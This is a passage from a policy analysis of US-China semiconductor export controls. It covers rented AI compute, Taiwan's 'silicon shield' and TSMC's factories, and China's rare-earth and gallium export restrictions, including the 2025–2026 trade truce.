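Congress could make some of these restrictions harder to reverse. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips used over a network. It had not become law by early December, and neither had the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Nanos and colleagues list both as laws that may still pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will have to be reintroduced. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress.

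The remote access bill would put the November rule on a firmer legal footing, because BIS said for seventeen years that renting out computing power was not an export. A later administration can also withdraw a rule much more easily than it can repeal a law. Meanwhile, the administration may tighten the controls on its own. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that it would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

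### Why China would not stay dependent

In the earlier model of trade and war, p is a state's estimate of the chance that it will keep its supplies in peacetime, and S is what it would lose without them. The United States has a lot of control over p, but if China expects to be cut off, it can reduce S by buying less or by buying only what it can soon replace. The United States could therefore gain the influence Lutnick wanted only if the Chinese government trusted it not to use that influence.

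Recent American policy gave China little reason to expect lasting access to Nvidia's chips. The US government blocked the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, then licensed a much better chip, and ten months later restricted the rental of such chips. Some of the relaxations came from trade deals, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect access to end when relations soured. A sale under these conditions raises this year's trade but may do little to raise expectations of future trade.

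China might have refused to depend on Nvidia in any case. It had sought self-sufficiency in chips since long before the controls, and it discouraged purchases just as American policy was becoming more permissive. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. But before the controls, the Chinese government let Nvidia take 95% of the market, by Huang's estimate. It may have done so because it trusted the supply or because Huawei had nothing good enough to offer, and the evidence doesn't show which. Either way, a few months of open sales did not overcome its reluctance to depend on Nvidia.

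Expectations have also fallen on the American side. Nvidia built hundreds of thousands of chips for customers who could not collect them, and it no longer includes H200 sales to China in its revenue forecasts. This could matter for peace because companies that profit from trade usually lobby to keep it going. Huang argued for years against tighter controls, but a company that earns little in China has less reason to lobby for access to that market, and its investors have less to fear from a crisis.

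Rented computing power probably gave the United States more leverage than any other form of Chinese dependence. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia could lose them on the first day of an embargo, while chips it has bought from Nvidia would keep working for years, so losing access to new ones would matter little in a short war. The operator of the data centre can also see who its customers are and roughly how much computing they use, which gives the American government a chance of finding out. If Chinese companies leave these data centres by February, China will have less to lose from a later conflict.

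This supports allowing rentals only if the computing power does not also make war more attractive. Opponents of the sales fear that stronger AI will give China a military advantage, which in the model means a higher N, the net gain from war apart from trade. Access to American chips would then raise both what China stands to lose from a war and what it hopes to gain, and there is no good way to measure which effect is larger. The leverage from rentals is probably modest, since a leadership willing to accept the losses of a war over Taiwan is unlikely to hold back to protect Tencent's access to rented chips.

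The November rule requires licences for rentals rather than banning them outright, so the United States could still restore access, perhaps as part of another trade deal. Chinese companies would probably accept because they need the computing power, but after the last two years they would be unwise to count on keeping that access.

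## Taiwan's chip factories as a deterrent to war

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, and China has threatened to take the island by force. Many people in Taiwan and abroad think the factories make an attack less likely. If they are right, anything that makes China or the United States less dependent on those factories makes war more likely.

### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the claim that the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack. Craig Addison, a technology journalist, coined the term in a newspaper article in 2000 and made it the title of a book the next year. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, adopted the phrase in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

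The claim that Taiwan's chip factories deter war combines two mechanisms. China holds back because a war would cut off the chips its own factories need, and the United States defends Taiwan, or at least looks likely to, because it needs the chips too. Either mechanism could fail without the other. If China made all its own chips, it would lose less from a war, but the United States would have as much reason as before to prevent one. If the United States did so instead, China would still be risking its supply but might worry less about having to fight the Americans.

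Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reported that American companies relied on TSMC to make 92% of the most advanced chips they designed, and that China relied on it for 70% of its chips. The Chinese figure is doubtful. The paper describes it in one place as a share of all the chips China needs and in another as a share of the shortfall after domestic production. China imported $350 billion worth of chips in 2020, while TSMC's entire revenue that year was about $45 billion. Chips sell for more than the foundry charges to make them, but that markup is probably too small to explain the difference.

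### What an invader would capture

Some Americans have worried that the factories make an attack more likely rather than less. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned in 2021 that the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind if China absorbed Taiwan. In 2022 a Chinese economist said publicly that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia.

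McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that China would gain little by seizing the factories. Fighting could damage them, and even a sudden loss of power can ruin equipment that takes months or years to replace. Many engineers would flee or refuse to work. Foreign suppliers could also cut the factories off, and McCallion cites an industry count of at least 50 bottlenecks in the supply chain, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

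Pham and Scholten argue that Taiwan is protected mainly by TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers, any of which could stop production. They replace the term "silicon shield" with "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made the same point when he said that nobody could control the company by force. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely.

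Few people dispute that an invader would struggle to run the factories, which removes one reason to invade. That reason was probably minor, since China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. Whether the fear of losing chips would hold China back is a separate question.

### Japan's oil and Taiwan's chips

In 1941 Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the US government froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch authorities followed. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in storage. The oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced more than Japan needed, and Japan attacked in December.

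The Dutch blew up oil wells and refineries in the East Indies as the Japanese arrived. Japanese engineers repaired many of them, and by 1943 output was back to about three quarters of its 1940 level. Japan's plan to use the oil eventually failed because American submarines sank the tankers carrying it home.

In the model from the opening section, a state does better by going to war than by staying at peace if N is greater than (p − q) × S. Here N is the net gain from war apart from trade, p is the chance of keeping supplies in peacetime, q is the chance of securing them by war, and S is the loss without them. The numbers below are again invented.

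| Case | S | p | q | (p − q) × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and oil, after the embargo | 100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −60 |
| China and chips, expecting trade to last | 100 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 88 |
| China and chips, expecting a cut-off | 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8 |
| China with its own tools and materials | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −6 |

The embargo gave Japan a reason to fight it would not otherwise have had. A chip embargo cannot do quite the same to China while q is near zero, because war would not bring the chips back. Expecting a cut-off can reduce the hurdle almost to zero, but not far below it. An embargo may still create other reasons to fight, such as a fear of falling behind for good, but those are counted in N.

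The last row is less reassuring. If China learned to make its own lithography machines, photoresist and spare parts, it would have less to lose from a war and a better chance of running captured factories, which would weaken both parts of Pham and Scholten's argument. The estimates given earlier for Chinese EUV machines suggest this is unlikely before the late 2030s, and by then China might have little need of TSMC's plants.

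### The evidence from past crises

Pham and Scholten's theory rests on their study *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026). It examines all international crises to see which escalated, comparing ordinary trade with trade in complex global value chains, in which a finished product depends on inputs from several countries. It concludes that these chains generally promote peace and that moving production home can unintentionally harm it. A case study of Taiwan, China and the United States illustrates the mechanism.

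The study uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). The researcher decides whether each case has certain features, such as heavy trade or a shared supply chain, and groups the cases that have the same combination. A combination's consistency is the share of its cases that had the outcome being studied, and its coverage is the share of all cases with that outcome that had the combination. Suppose 20 crises involved rivals who shared a complex supply chain, and 18 of these ended without escalation. The consistency would be 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. If 60 crises in total ended without escalation, the coverage would be 18 ÷ 60, or 0.3.

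Ide and Mello's *QCA in International Relations* reviewed every empirical study in the field's journals from 1987 to 2020 that used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), and found that the method was especially common in research on peace and conflict. QCA suits questions where causes work in combination. But it doesn't estimate how much a shared supply chain lowers the chance of war, so the model can't use a number from this study. Results can also change if the researcher changes the cutoff between "heavy" and "light" trade or reclassifies a few cases.

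The study also covers only disputes that became crises, so it will understate the effect of supply chains if they work mainly by stopping disputes from getting that far. It could also overstate the effect, because countries that share complex supply chains tend to be rich and are often allies, and might settle their crises peacefully anyway. Supply chains as concentrated as the one for advanced chips are recent, and most past crises happened without one. Taiwan is therefore the most important case, but American military power could explain the absence of war there so far equally well.

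Supply chains are also hard to measure. If China exports a $1,000 phone that contains $400 of foreign parts, ordinary statistics count the whole $1,000 as a Chinese export. Yanıkkaya and Tat's *Can Global Value Chain Participation Mitigate Conflict Between Nations* avoids this by tracking the value that each country adds. That is a better measure of trade but not of chokepoints, because a cheap chemical may add little value and still be impossible to replace. Pham and Scholten's result seems to offer modest support for a mechanism that was already plausible.

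### How the protection could wear away

Pham and Scholten think the United States is itself dismantling this protection, through export controls and subsidies for American factories. They compare this to a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself leave both less safe, but with supply chains in place of weapons. Taiwan is also taking part. In 2025 Daily Maverick reported from Taipei that Taiwan wanted "supply chain independence from China", and President Lai Ching-te called for democracies to build a resilient chip supply together.

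They concede that their conclusion depends on when war is most likely. If the risk is spread over decades, preserving the supply chain makes sense because it would restrain China for that whole period. If the risk is concentrated in the next few years, denying China advanced chips now may be worth the later loss of restraint. But they doubt that recent policy has delivered even this short-term benefit, because the United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened its export controls. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and state in advance when each control will end.

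This advice also has a weakness, because China has already lost access to EUV machines and TSMC's best AI chips. The risk of losing Japanese photoresist, parts for older lithography machines and ordinary Taiwanese chips probably restrains it more, which is an argument for not restricting those supplies in peacetime.

### How much chips count in Beijing

Many China specialists doubt that chips matter much to Beijing's decision whether to attack Taiwan. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, argues that Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible than about any economic loss, and that it would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. The article concludes that China's dependence on the chips is unlikely to protect Taiwan. Yet it also accepts that the chips make Beijing more reluctant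 to use force by increasing the losses a war would bring, which is the effect most supporters of the "silicon shield" idea have in mind.

In the model, a formal declaration of independence would sharply raise N, because China's leaders would expect to lose Taiwan permanently, and perhaps their own hold on power, if they did nothing. No plausible value of S would then be enough to deter an attack. Chips could matter more in a year when China's leaders are considering an attack but nothing forces them to decide, so the silicon shield, if it works, gives them a reason to postpone a war.

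McCallion reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If economic losses can deter China, it will probably wait to attack until it is self-sufficient in chips. If China is willing to accept a war with the United States, which would do far more damage than a chip shortage, the shortage will not stop it. In the first case, chips do deter China for now. In the second, McCallion treats the two harms as alternatives, but China would suffer both, and the added harm can matter to a government that is close to undecided. Still, McCallion is surely right that a chip shortage would be a small part of the total damage.

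China's military exercises around Taiwan are weaker evidence than *Taiwan Strait and the Semiconductor Crisis* suggests when it cites them as proof that reliance on Taiwanese chips has not restrained Beijing. China kept receiving the chips throughout the exercises, so it put little of the trade at risk. A government that wanted to intimidate Taiwan without the losses of a war would likely hold exercises like these.

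Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a harder case. Pham and Scholten answer that Moscow wanted land, oil, gas and other resources that an occupier can extract. But Russia also depended on chokepoint goods. TSMC made processors for Russian designers until sanctions stopped it in early 2022, and Russian missiles contained Western chips. Russia invaded anyway and then bought many of the chips it needed through intermediaries in other countries. This suggests that q should include smuggling as well as conquest, at least for small, common chips that a buyer can hide in ordinary trade. China's economy needs far more chips than Russia's, so smuggling could replace a smaller share of them, though it might still meet the needs of China's armed forces.

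### Blockades

The argument about useless factories concerns invasion, but China has other options. *Taiwan The Cost of conflict* (2024), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, describes three possible crises: a sea and land invasion lasting more than 180 days, a semi-permanent blockade, and a blockade that China repeatedly imposes and lifts.

A strict blockade would soon stop the factories, because Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores only enough liquefied natural gas for about eleven days. Under a looser blockade, they might keep running. China could insist on inspecting ships bound for Taiwan, let fuel and chemicals through, and gradually take control over who receives the island's chips. The factories would stay intact and keep their engineers and their contracts with foreign suppliers.

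Those suppliers' governments could then stop TSMC by withholding parts, but their own companies are its biggest customers. In the model, q would no longer be close to zero. If China thought it had a 40% chance of keeping the chips flowing on its own terms, the hurdle in the third row of the table would fall from 8 to −30. In *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it* (Chandran, 2026), Eyck Freymann, author of a book on defending Taiwan, says the shocks of the pandemic were nothing compared with those a serious interruption of Taiwan's chips would cause. Fear of an interruption gives an attacker leverage if it can threaten one without suffering most of the consequences.

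Pham and Scholten reply that the threat of cutting China off could also deter a blockade, provided governments make clear beforehand which actions would trigger the cutoff and what would end it. This is possible in principle, but CoCom's former members now struggle to agree even on ordinary export controls. During an on-and-off blockade, they could repeatedly decide that the latest inspection was too minor to trigger the cutoff.

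### Would the United States fight for chips?

Taiwan's chip factories give the United States a strong reason to prevent a war over the island, but a much weaker reason to enter one that has started. A war would probably stop the factories whether or not the United States joined in, so American forces could not save the chip supply by fighting. This weakens the part of the "silicon shield" argument that expects the United States to defend Taiwan for its chips.

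McCallion compares the cost of losing Taiwan's chips with the cost of a war. An industry study estimated that a year without Taiwanese foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. RAND, an American research organisation that works mostly for the government, estimated in 2016 that a year of severe war with China would reduce American economic output by 5–10%, or roughly $0.9–1.9 trillion at the time. That estimate doesn't count deaths or the risk of nuclear weapons. McCallion therefore thinks the United States should calm relations with Beijing and use the time to find other sources of chips. Building up American forces might instead convince China that its chance to attack was passing.

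This comparison leaves out other reasons for defending Taiwan that many American officials consider more important, such as the island's position and the trust of allies like Japan. The United States also backed Taiwan before chips mattered, in the crises of the 1950s and again in 1996, when it sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. TSMC was then nine years old and had a small share of the industry. Chips have probably added to an existing commitment. McCallion suggests that the belief that chips protect the island has also encouraged Taiwan to spend too little on its own defence.

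### The proposal to destroy the factories

*Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could deter an invasion by promising to defeat it. Under their plan, China would conquer an island that was costly to hold and would lose its most important chip supplier during a war. The title comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole under a broken nest.

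A threat by Taiwan to destroy its own chip plants is hard to believe, because once an invasion had begun it would gain little by wrecking its economy. McKinney and Harris suggested a system that would destroy the plants automatically once someone had confirmed an invasion, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. An automatic system would make the threat more credible but add the danger of a mistake, much as automatic nuclear retaliation would. Someone would have to decide what counts as an invasion, perhaps during a blockade or after the seizure of a small outlying island.

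Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the island's chip plants in a war. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that there was no need to blow up the plants because they could not operate without foreign equipment. In 2023 Seth Moulton, an American congressman, mentioned the proposal at a conference as one idea in circulation, and Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, replied that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of its facilities. The factories provide people on the island with jobs and income, and would be a large part of what they needed to recover after a war. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (Liu, 2026), written from a Taiwanese university, treats the concentration of chipmaking as a source of vulnerability as well as influence. Threats from a friendly country to bomb the plants illustrate that vulnerability.

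Chen's reply fits the model, in which q is already almost zero and destroying the plants would only lower it to zero. Demolition would make the loss last longer, since China and everyone else would lose the factories for years even if the war ended quickly. That raises S for China, but it hurts America's allies just as badly. The Dutch oil fields are a discouraging precedent. Japan expected demolitions but invaded anyway, sending paratroopers to capture refineries before the Dutch could destroy them. Chip plants are much harder to repair than oil wells, so demolition would deny China more than it denied Japan, but an attacker who wants the territory would have little reason to care.

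### If the factories supply only China's rival

Both parts of the silicon shield argument assume that China wants Taiwan's factories to keep running. Export controls have weakened that assumption for AI chips, because TSMC makes Nvidia's best processors for American companies but is not allowed to make comparable ones for China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that an invasion would therefore damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's.

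If Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide the balance of power, they would see the loss of the factories as a gain, which raises N. The usual reassurance that China could not run the factories would then be irrelevant, because its aim would be to put them out of action. Missiles or a long power cut would be enough to do that without an invasion. The most worrying case is a race in which a government expects the next generation of AI to give its rival a decisive advantage, and may see the factories as the easiest place to slow that rival down.

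Trade with Taiwan still gives China a reason to avoid war, though a weaker one each year. Chinese companies buy Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and appliances, and factories in China assemble foreign products that contain them. But the share of Taiwan's exports going to mainland China and Hong Kong fell from about 44% in 2020 to about 27% in 2025, largely because American demand for AI servers grew so quickly. Chinese customers' share of TSMC's revenue fell from about a fifth in 2019 to about a tenth in 2024, and the foundry provisions of the November 2026 rule will probably reduce it further.

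The damage from war itself is a much larger deterrent than the loss of Taiwan's chips. RAND's study put the cost to China of a year of severe war at 25–35% of its output, several times the American loss. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost China 16.7% of its output in the first year and the United States 6.7%, while a blockade would cost China 8.9% and the United States 3.3%. These figures rest on many guesses, but both studies find that China would lose a much larger share of its output than the United States. Most of the loss would come from trade, finance and shipping, and would happen even if China imported no chips from Taiwan.

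The gain in AI would also be smaller and slower than it first appears. Losing Taiwan would cut off new chips, but American companies would keep those they already had. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%. Huawei could not close that gap quickly. Its 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal roughly 750,000 H100s, at the rate used earlier of two Ascend 950s to one H100. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of the year. If they were still renting that much when a war began, they could lose more computing power in the first week than Huawei makes in a year. SMIC would suffer too, because Japan would probably stop selling it photoresist.

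In 2026 the Chinese government kept some 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong rather than let its companies use them. It would probably have taken the chips if it had thought the next year or two of AI development would settle the rivalry. Its view could change, and the AI argument would then deserve more weight, but for now Beijing seems unlikely to accept a loss of a sixth or more of its output to slow down American AI.

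### What Arizona changes

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the main American attempt to reduce dependence on Taiwan. The first factory began volume production on a 4 nm process at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC displayed the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By January 2026 TSMC had finished the building for a second factory and was constructing a third. It planned to start 3 nm production in the second factory in the second half of 2027. Its $165 billion plan for the site includes six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

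TSMC's Arizona plants do not yet give the United States an independent supply. The first Blackwell wafers made there had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and in early 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant. The chips' high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from South Korea. Taiwan's government also requires TSMC to keep its newest processes in Taiwan. TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer chips to be in Arizona once all its planned plants there are built, so most would remain in Taiwan. The industry study that McCallion cites estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

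Pham and Scholten fear that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan if it no longer needs the island's factories. Yet they approve of the Arizona plant as an example of "friendshoring" because it still depends on allied suppliers. These positions are consistent only if the plant stays fairly small. Its foreign inputs keep the United States dependent on the Netherlands and Japan, but the United States is supposed to defend Taiwan because it depends on Taiwan's factories, and each new factory in Arizona reduces that dependence.

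Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has argued the opposite. In September 2025 he proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs. He said this would leave the country better able to protect Taiwan, since it could not count on shipping chips out of a war zone. His argument has some merit, because a country whose weapons and data centres run short within months would be under pressure to settle early, and one with its own supply could fight for longer. But it concerns the United States' ability to defend Taiwan, whereas Pham and Scholten's argument is about its willingness to do so. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the proposal, and in early 2026 she said that moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States was impossible.

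The Arizona plants will probably have little effect on the American commitment to Taiwan for the next several years. Even after TSMC completes its plan, 70% of the newest capacity will still be in Taiwan, so a war would be an economic disaster for the United States, and the non-economic reasons for defending the island would remain. The effect on the timing of a Chinese attack is harder to judge, because the plants create opposite incentives. If China's leaders mainly fear American intervention, they have reason to wait until the United States needs Taiwan less, but if they mainly want to deprive the United States of AI chips, they have reason to act before the Arizona plants can replace Taiwan's supply. Fear of intervention probably matters more to them, since American military power is so far a much greater obstacle to taking Taiwan than American AI is, and waiting also gives China time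 to build its own chip supply.

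## Rare earths, gallium and the trade truce

China has no advanced chips to withhold from the United States, so it has responded to American chip controls by restricting exports of metals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It has tightened these restrictions in steps since 2023, and in October 2025 the pressure helped bring about a truce in which each side suspended some of its newest controls. The truce is a partial test of whether two rivals will show restraint when each can stop the other's factories.

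### What the metals do, and why China refines them

Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that handle high frequencies and voltages better than silicon does. These semiconductors amplify radio signals in phones and military radars. Germanium goes into fibre-optic cable and the infrared lenses of night-vision equipment. AI processors consist mostly of silicon, so a shortage of either metal would hurt radar makers long before it hurt Nvidia.

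Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common but seldom occur in rich deposits. Their most valuable use is in magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, the strongest permanent magnets on sale. A little dysprosium or terbium, two of the heavier rare earths, keeps the magnets working when they get hot. These magnets turn the motors of electric cars and drones and move the wafer inside a lithography machine. Chipmakers also polish surfaces with cerium oxide and line their etching machines with yttrium oxide, which resists the corrosive gas inside. Yttrium coatings also protect the hottest parts of jet engines.

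China refines 91% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of the main type of neodymium magnet, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. China mines a smaller share, about 60% by an International Energy Agency estimate that The Wire China cites. China also produces 99% of the world's raw gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

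China's dominance in rare earths comes mostly from refining rather than geology. Rare earths are so alike chemically that separating them takes hundreds of tanks, and the process leaves toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. China accepted the pollution and built up the skills over decades while refineries elsewhere closed. Low prices now keep competitors out. Lanthanum oxide, which oil refineries use to make petrol, sold for about $1 a kilogram in 2025, too little for most producers outside China to recover their costs.

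Gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and the world uses less than a thousand tonnes of it a year. Refineries outside China could extract it, but few companies will invest in such a small market when Chinese producers can undercut them.

### From licences to a ban

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its controls on lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. Recorded exports of both metals fell to zero that month while companies waited for permission, then partly recovered. Prices rose for foreign buyers, but no government relaxed its chip controls in response. The United States tightened its controls again in October, and within three days China announced that it would require export licences for graphite, which is used in batteries. It added antimony, used in ammunition and flame retardants, in 2024.

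On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned some sales to the United States outright. One clause stopped exports of any dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a second clause, which applied to all American buyers, forbade in principle dual-use exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and required stricter checks on graphite.

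The ban had less effect than it seemed to, partly because the licensing system had already stopped direct shipments of gallium and germanium metal to the United States. Chinese customs recorded none in the first ten months of 2024. American buyers also found indirect routes. In the five months after the ban, they imported almost as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined. Neither government backed down for eleven months.

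### The rare-earth controls of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets that contain them. The rule applied to every country, so it affected American allies as well. China's magnet exports in May were 73.4% lower than a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

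Carmakers suffered first because they kept few magnets in stock. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese customs data, cites reports that some manufacturers held about a week's supply. The magnets in a car's small motors are a tiny part of its price, but the factory can't finish the car without them. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan.

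In May the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days. American officials then accused China of holding back licences, and the United States restricted sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane. In a second agreement in June, China promised to speed up licences and the United States withdrew its new restrictions. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* predicted that the arrangement would probably be temporary. Both sides had lowered their tariffs, but China kept its licensing system, which gave it a means of pressure it had not had in March.

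### October 2025 and the 0.1% rule

On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the list. This "affiliates rule" would have added thousands of Chinese companies.

China announced its own expansion on 9 October. It added five more rare earths to its controls and restricted the export of refining and magnet-making technology. It also copied the foreign direct product rule, which the United States had used to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. From December, a company anywhere in the world would need Chinese permission to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value (one cent in a $10 magnet), or if its maker had used Chinese technology.

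China intended to refuse most licences for military users and to review chip applications case by case. One assessment that Evenett cites found that moving an American processor from an American factory to an American laboratory could require Chinese approval. Trump responded by threatening a further 100% tariff and controls on important software.

None of the new Chinese rules had yet stopped a shipment, but companies were already struggling with the April ones. The EU's trade commissioner reported that China was approving only half of licence applications that month. China had probably prepared the new controls for the meeting between Trump and Xi at the end of the month, and used the American affiliates rule as an occasion to announce them. It can hardly have drafted such a detailed system in the ten days after that rule.

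### Nexperia

During the same weeks, a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia was stopping car factories. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, sells more than 100 billion components a year, many of them diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of the chips from those wafers to China for packaging.

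On 30 September, a day after the affiliates rule extended American restrictions to Nexperia, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse the company's decisions. It feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang the following week. The Dutch government said it had acted on its own concerns, but court papers showed that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape American restrictions.

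China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. Before the end of the month, Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Nexperia's chips were not advanced, and other companies make similar ones, but carmakers test a part for months before they approve it. Nexperia was therefore a chokepoint for about as long as that testing takes.

China began to exempt civilian exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on the 19th. But the company remained divided. Its European managers had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory, and the factory no longer took instructions from Nijmegen. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended.

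Within five days, an American rule about subsidiaries was followed by a Dutch order about one chief executive and then a Chinese export ban. The damage fell partly on a Japanese company's workers in Mexico, although neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government seems to have intended to close car factories. A military crisis could spread in the same way if each government reacts to the previous step without knowing who its own response will hurt.

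### What the truce settled

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year and to issue general licences, which let a customer receive repeated shipments. It also suspended the gallium ban until 27 November 2026 but left the clause on military users in force. In return, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10% (Bruegel, 2025).

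The White House said that under the deal China would effectively remove all its current and proposed controls on critical minerals, while the Chinese government described much smaller commitments, according to Brookings' *What happened when Trump met Xi*. The Chinese version was closer to what happened, since the April 2025 licensing system stayed in force.

The Wire China concluded that the rare-earth restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. That seems right, though China's gain was limited. China gave up a rule that had not yet taken effect in return for Washington suspending one that had been in force for a month, but the older American controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place.

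### What China shipped afterwards

Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. Magnet shipments were 25% above average worldwide, 50% above average to Japan and 36% above average to the European Union. The United States, which had negotiated the truce, was the only large customer to receive less than in any of the four previous years.

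Estimates of the American shortfall vary with the product and the period of comparison. The table draws on Evenett and the Center on Global Energy Policy, as well as Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026), MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, and Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), which summarizes work by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin.

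| Source | Shipments to the United States | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenett | Magnets, November 2025 to April 2026 | Same months in the four previous years | −9% |
| Center on Global Energy Policy | Magnets, year to April 2026 | Previous year | −22% |
| Semafor | Magnets, 2026 to July | Average for 2022–2024 | −20% |
| MiningMX | Magnets, August 2026 | August 2025 | −13% |
| Newsroom America | Rare earths, a year after the truce | Before the restrictions | nearly −75% |

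The magnet figures differ partly because the year to April 2026 includes the worst months of 2025. The last figure apparently covers metals and compounds, which have recovered much less than magnets. Yttrium is an extreme case. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that the United States received 333 tons in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tons in a similar period afterwards. Aerospace companies began to ration yttrium.

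China may be punishing the United States for the trade war, as Evenett suggests, but lower demand could explain part of the fall in magnet shipments, and companies may buy less when they expect trouble with licences. In February 2026, China blacklisted twenty Japanese companies after Japan's prime minister had made remarks about defending Taiwan. CSIS treats the restrictions as an attempt to deter Japanese support for the island. Evenett found no sign that China had cut off Japanese buyers in general, but a ban on twenty companies might not show up in national totals.

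### The test of November 2026

The truce was due to expire in November 2026, but in September the two governments agreed to extend it. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States did the same for its affiliates rule, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

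A week later, the United States published its rule on rented computing power. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps exporting minerals. The rule appeared to break Washington's side of that bargain.

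China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. This was better evidence of restraint than the extensions of 9 November, which both sides had agreed to before the chip rule appeared.

One explanation is that China had too much to lose. It still depends on foreign chipmaking tools, and American officials could respond to a gallium ban by restricting more of them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls".

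The Straits Times also suggests that a trade war would be an unwelcome distraction for Xi from domestic politics. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, at which Xi is likely to seek a fourth term, and an investigation into a fourth member of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, began on the day of the mineral announcement.

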